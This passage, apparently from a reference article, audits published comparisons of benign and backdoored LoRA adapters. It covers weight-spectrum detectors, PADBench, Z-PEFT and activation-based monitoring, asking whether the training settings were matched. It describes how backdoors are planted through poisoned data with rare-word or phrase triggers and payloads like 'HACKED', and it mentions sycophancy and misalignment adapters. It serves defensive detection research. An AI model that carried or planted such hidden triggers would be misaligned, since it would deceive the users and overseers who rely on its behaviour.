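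The steering adapters didn't work either, and made the model repeat tokens incoherently at every strength Paul tried. The main judge, a safety classifier, rated 99.4 per cent of this output as unsafe, but GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 responses. Paul accepts that the failed method may explain the opposite geometry. The sycophancy adapters were also the only ones in the two preprints aimed at a persona, so neither preprint has a matched comparison for that kind of behaviour.

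## Which published comparisons omitted or did not report these controls?

If a paper doesn't report a setting such as the learning rate, both groups may still have been trained with the same value. Researchers who train both groups with one script usually get equal settings and may see no reason to list them. A fair audit covers the paper, the appendix and the code, and records each setting as matched, unmatched or not reported. The verdicts below are based only on the papers and their appendices, so a setting marked "not reported" may still appear in a training script. Uncited calculations are this reference's own.

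Readers can recover some unreported settings from released adapters. The configuration files give the rank and α, and comparing the A matrices can show whether adapters share a seed, since A barely changed during training in Ban and Ji's runs. The other settings usually have to come from the training script.

### 400 benign adapters and 100 poisoned ones

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues make the strongest claim that backdoors change the shape of the spectrum. They posted their preprint in February 2026 as *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* and later revised it as *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. The first version compares 400 benign Llama-3.2-3B adapters, trained on eight datasets, with 100 poisoned ones. Half the poisoned adapters respond to a rare word and half to a phrase or pattern, and poisoned examples make up 1, 3 or 5 per cent of their training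 data.

On a held-out test, the detector correctly classified 49 of 50 benign adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, or 97 per cent overall. One false alarm in 50 is compatible with a true false alarm rate between about 0.1 and 11 per cent. The revision reports perfect separation on held-out adapters for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The poisoned and benign adapters all have rank 16, but neither version's text gives the learning rate, α, weight decay or training length for either group. The revision uses "matched" to mean that the collection of adapters has the same composition for each base model. This makes the three base models easier to compare, but the poisoned and benign adapters for one model may still have been trained differently.

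The tasks may also differ between the groups. The first version doesn't report how the poisoned adapters were divided among the eight datasets, and the benign test adapters came from only four of them. An uneven division would have let the classifier succeed partly by recognising tasks.

The numbers in a worked example in the first version's appendix contradict each other, so the example can't help a reader judge the size of the effect. It lists a poisoned adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5, a Frobenius norm of 12.3 and an energy concentration of 0.92. That concentration implies that the singular values add up to 8.5/0.92, or about 9.2, but the Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum.

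The averages for the benign adapters have a similar problem. The first version adds up four rank-16 updates, so the sum has at most 64 non-zero singular values. With an average concentration of 0.65, the average entropy can be at most 2.1 nats, or 3.0 bits, but the table gives 3.2. The numbers may be only illustrative, and the mistake doesn't affect the test results.

### What the rank sweep tested

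The revision includes a sweep of layers and ranks, but this may not supply the missing control, because the sweep's composite score may depend more on activations than on weights. The four parts of the score are the AUC and the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier), a measure of how far two distributions differ, and the size of the spectral change. The first version describes the first three as measurements of the model's activations.

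| | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 21 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | | | 0.61 | |
| Rank 16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Rank 32 | | | 0.75 | |

The rank sweep shows where the two groups are easiest to tell apart, but not whether their training settings matched, because a learning rate mismatch at rank 16 would probably exist at ranks 8 and 32 too. It weakens the first version's argument that a backdoor blends into fine-tuning noise at rank 32, because the score falls only from 0.79 to 0.75.

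### Evidence that the backdoor itself matters

Another experiment in the revision is harder to explain by mismatched settings. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the leading singular direction of the attention output matrix in layer 21 of Llama and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it promotes most. They then recorded the position of the first token related to "HACK", which begins the backdoor's output, or 21 if no such token appeared.

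| Poisoned share of training data | Average position of first "HACK" token |
|---|---|
| Benign | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

A higher learning rate alone would not put "HACK" into the leading direction of the update. The poisoned adapters can also be compared with each other if they differ only in how much poisoned data they were trained on. A strong backdoor of this kind very probably occupies the leading direction.

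The 1 per cent adapters are harder to interpret. Their leading direction almost never reveals the payload, but the detector is supposed to flag them too. It might be detecting a weaker form of the same effect, or a difference in how the two groups were trained.

The researchers could distinguish these explanations with sham poisoning, which means running the poisoning script with the share of poisoned examples set to zero. If the sham adapters score like the benign ones, differences in settings can't explain the detector's success. If they score like the poisoned ones, the detector has learned to recognise the script. This test works even if nobody remembers the original settings, as long as the script still exists.

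The preprint's citations don't establish that backdoors concentrate the spectrum. For this claim, the first version cites 2018 work by Tran and colleagues, which it describes as finding outliers in the covariance of features. Features are a model's internal responses to data, not its weights. It also cites *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026), whose subtitle is about low-rank adaptation "against backdoors", meaning LoRA as a defence. An explanation of why LoRA fails to remove a backdoor wouldn't show that an adapter that implants one has a concentrated spectrum. The claim needs direct comparisons of poisoned and benign adapters.

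### PADBench and PEFTGuard

*PEFTGuard* introduced PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters, together with its detector. By a count of its published list, 5,900 are benign and 7,400 have backdoors. The benign and backdoored groups being compared share a base model, dataset, fine-tuning method and rank, and each group usually has 250 adapters. Each adapter trains on a random sample of the dataset, and 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned in the backdoored group.

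This is much closer to a matched comparison than one that uses unrelated benign tasks. The benign and backdoored adapters also do their ordinary task about equally well. On AG News, a dataset for sorting news articles by topic, the benign adapters are 94.0 per cent accurate, and the four backdoored groups range from 93.8 to 94.3 per cent.

The paper doesn't report the adapters' learning rate, α, weight decay or training length. It lists a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵, but these are for the neural network that classifies the adapters.

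The AG News data allow a partial check for a mismatch in training settings, because the same 250 benign adapters are compared with four different attacks. If all the backdoored adapters had been trained at a higher learning rate than the benign ones, for example, a classifier that relied on this difference would recognise every attack after training on any one of them. But a classifier trained on the RIPPLES attack, which inserts rare words, had AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.72 on the other three. That classifier therefore probably did not rely mainly on a mismatch shared by all four attacks, though the backdoored groups might still differ in settings from one another.

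Another result suggests that the detector doesn't need a working backdoor. PADBench's backdoored adapters for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that redistributes rank between modules during training, have an average attack success of 11.2 per cent, but a classifier trained on adapters of this type identified them with 100 per cent accuracy. *PEFTGuard* deliberately includes weak backdoors because even one that rarely succeeds can be dangerous. But as with Lelle's failed backdoors, the poisoned data or something else about the training changes the weights detectably whether or not the attack works, so this result doesn't show what a working backdoor does to the weights.

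The AdaLoRA results also show why comparisons have to match the fine-tuning method. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters, so the groups still differed, but in the opposite direction. Having more AdaLoRA adapters in one group than the other could create, hide or reverse a difference.

The detector did better than Lelle's threshold when the rank changed. After training on rank 256 alone, it classified adapters at ranks from 8 to 1,024 with at least 98.7 per cent accuracy, and adapters at rank 2,048 with 96 per cent. It uses the complete query and value updates rather than one summary number, which may be why a fixed decision rule still worked at other ranks. These results don't show that the training settings were matched, because a detector that relied on a mismatch present at every rank would work equally well across ranks.

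### The same adapters, summarised by their spectra

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained a detector on PADBench's adapters and made none of their own. Their comparison therefore inherits both PADBench's matching and its missing settings. They calculated 16 spectral statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units into which an attention module divides its work. These include the eight largest singular values, three measures of size and five of shape. (Their kurtosis describes the list of singular values, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the entries of ΔW, so the two can't be compared.)

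In one experiment, they trained on three AG News attacks and tested on the fourth. The table gives the AUC for their detector, for PEFTGuard limited to 24 hours of training, and for the five-statistic detector from *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*.

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent (adds a sentence) | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
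| RIPPLES (adds rare words) | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic (changes sentence structure) | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd (changes writing style) | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

The five-statistic detector was no better than guessing on PADBench, which shows that the statistics can fail outside the collection on which they were developed. This doesn't refute the original result, because almost everything had changed, including the base model, the attacks and the rank, which was 256 instead of 16. PADBench also provides only the query and value updates, so the detector had two matrices instead of the usual four. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the revised detector, which keeps the four attention matrices separate.

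Z-PEFT's success has two possible explanations. Different backdoors may change the spectrum in a similar way, or the backdoored adapters may all differ from the benign ones in some training setting. Either would help a detector recognise an attack it hadn't seen. But when the researchers trained a detector on a much wider mix of adapters and left out the "Alpaca" backdoor, the AUC was only 0.635, which is some evidence against a universal effect of either kind.

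AG News has only one benign group for all four attacks, so leaving an attack out of training doesn't automatically leave out any benign adapters. Unless the test uses benign adapters that weren't in the training set, the classifier may label them correctly only because it was trained on them.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested transfer between ranks by leaving out one rank at a time. The AUC was at least 0.98 for ranks from 8 to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048. To calculate accuracy, they set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in each test set, which a defender wouldn't know. So, unlike PEFTGuard's, their accuracy figures can't show whether one threshold works at every rank. As they acknowledge, the figures measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from the rest, not how accurate the detector would be in practice.

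### A method that doesn't compare groups of adapters

Some work on singular vectors needs few of these controls. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the weights of a base model from those of one fine-tuned version. They take the 20 leading output directions of the difference for each of two matrices in every layer, and measure how closely the model's activations align with each direction while it processes ordinary prompts. The method flags any new prompt that pushes an alignment outside the range seen so far. In models with backdoors, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the responses to triggered prompts and fewer than 1 per cent of benign ones.

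Triggered and ordinary prompts pass through the same weights, so a difference in learning rate or rank can't explain why their activations differ. This comparison needs matched prompts instead. In a case study, Zhong and Raghunathan used 313 harmful prompts and had a language model write a harmless prompt with similar syntax for each. The direction they examined separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

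Training settings would matter if someone used the method to compare behaviours, for example to claim that backdoors are easier to monitor than forgotten knowledge. Zhong and Raghunathan mostly used models that other people had published, to limit the influence of their own training procedures. That avoids one source of bias, but the models then differ in many settings at once.

In their case study, the direction that separated the triggered prompts had only the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix, so a backdoor can be clearly present without occupying the leading direction. This is relevant to the claim that a backdoor dominates the update, but the example is a single model poisoned during reinforcement learning, and LoRA adapters may behave differently.

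### Why do norms win in one study and shape in another?

Lelle's matched comparison and the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues point in opposite directions. In Lelle's adapters, the norms separated the groups and concentration was close to chance. In the first version of the other study, kurtosis and concentration received 81 per cent of the classifier's weight, compared with 15 per cent for the Frobenius norm and largest singular value together. Norms were also the weakest features in the revision. (Entropy received only 4 per cent in the first version, but it overlaps so much with concentration that a regression can give nearly all the credit to one of them.)

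The proportion of poisoned examples in the training set can't easily explain the disagreement. It was 2.7 to 4.2 per cent in Lelle's main group, which is within the other study's range of 1 to 5 per cent. Four other explanations are plausible.

The benign tasks could explain why norms did badly. In Lelle's main experiment, poisoning raised the norms by less than 3 per cent, which was visible because all the adapters learned the same task. Across eight unrelated tasks, ordinary variation could easily hide a change that small, though this doesn't explain why concentration did well.

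The choice of trained layers may explain that part. Lelle trained 196 modules. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe their adapters as targeting layer 21, and the revision refers to "the finetuned layer", which suggests that they trained only one. If so, four matrices had to produce the whole backdoor, and the backdoor could take up a larger share of each update. PADBench's adapters cover all layers, which might be one reason a summary of layer 21 failed there.

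The payloads also differ. To print "HACKED", the adapter must promote a word that benign adapters never learn to produce, and the vocabulary experiment found that word in the leading direction. Lelle's backdoor only switches between two labels that the clean adapters also use. But the payload probably isn't the full explanation. On AG News, PADBench's backdoors also produce an ordinary label, "World", yet Z-PEFT still relied more on shape than size, with concentration and kurtosis contributing most for RIPPLES. Those contributions show what the classifier used, but they don't measure how well norms alone would have worked.

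The poisoned adapters may have been trained with different settings, but longer training or a higher learning rate doesn't explain the result well. Either should have made their norms stand out, and norms were the weakest features, though variation among the eight tasks might have hidden a difference. A mismatch in the number of passes over the data, or in answer length, could also have affected the shape of the spectrum more than its size.

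One experiment could test most of these explanations. Starting from Lelle's settings, a researcher would train adapters in every layer or in one late layer, with a backdoor that either switches the label or prints a fixed word. Each backdoored adapter would have a clean partner trained with the same seed and in the same layers. Eight pairs for each of the four combinations would require 64 adapters.

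- If concentration separates the pairs only when the backdoor prints a fixed word, the payload is responsible.
- If it does so only when training covers one layer, the choice of layers is responsible.
- If it separates them only when both conditions hold, the two causes work together.
- If it never separates them, unequal settings or differences between tasks become the leading explanations for the original result.

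Training benign adapters for several unrelated tasks at the same settings would show whether task variety hides the effect on norms. Sham poisoning with the original scripts would then test the settings directly.

### The studies side by side

Most of this work concerns backdoors. Neither PADBench nor the collection from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues includes adapters trained on a persona. Paul's steered sycophancy adapters didn't work, and the comparison of narrow and general misalignment described earlier doesn't show how either differs from a benign adapter. Results about the spectra of backdoored adapters may not hold for adapters trained on character traits, which have no trigger.

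In the table, "matched" applies only to the groups named in the second column. The first two studies also do not report α or weight decay, while Lelle's main comparison matches both.

| Study | Groups compared | Rank | Learning rate | Training length | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Benign and poisoned | Matched | Not reported | Not reported | Eight benign tasks; first version doesn't give the poisoned adapters' division among them |
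| *PEFTGuard* (PADBench) | Benign and backdoored | Matched within each configuration | Not reported | Not reported | Same dataset, with 5% poisoned in one group |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | PADBench's groups | As PADBench | As PADBench | As PADBench | As PADBench |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | No groups of adapters | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Prompts need matching instead |
| Lelle, main comparison | Clean and poisoned | Matched | Matched | Matched in steps | Same task, with poisoned examples added |
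| Paul, two objectives | Inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness | Matched | Matched | Same range of steps | Different preference data, 200 examples each |
| Paul, benign comparison | Benign (supervised) and harmful (DPO) | Apparently matched | Not reported for benign group | Not reported for benign group | Number of benign examples not reported; training method unmatched |
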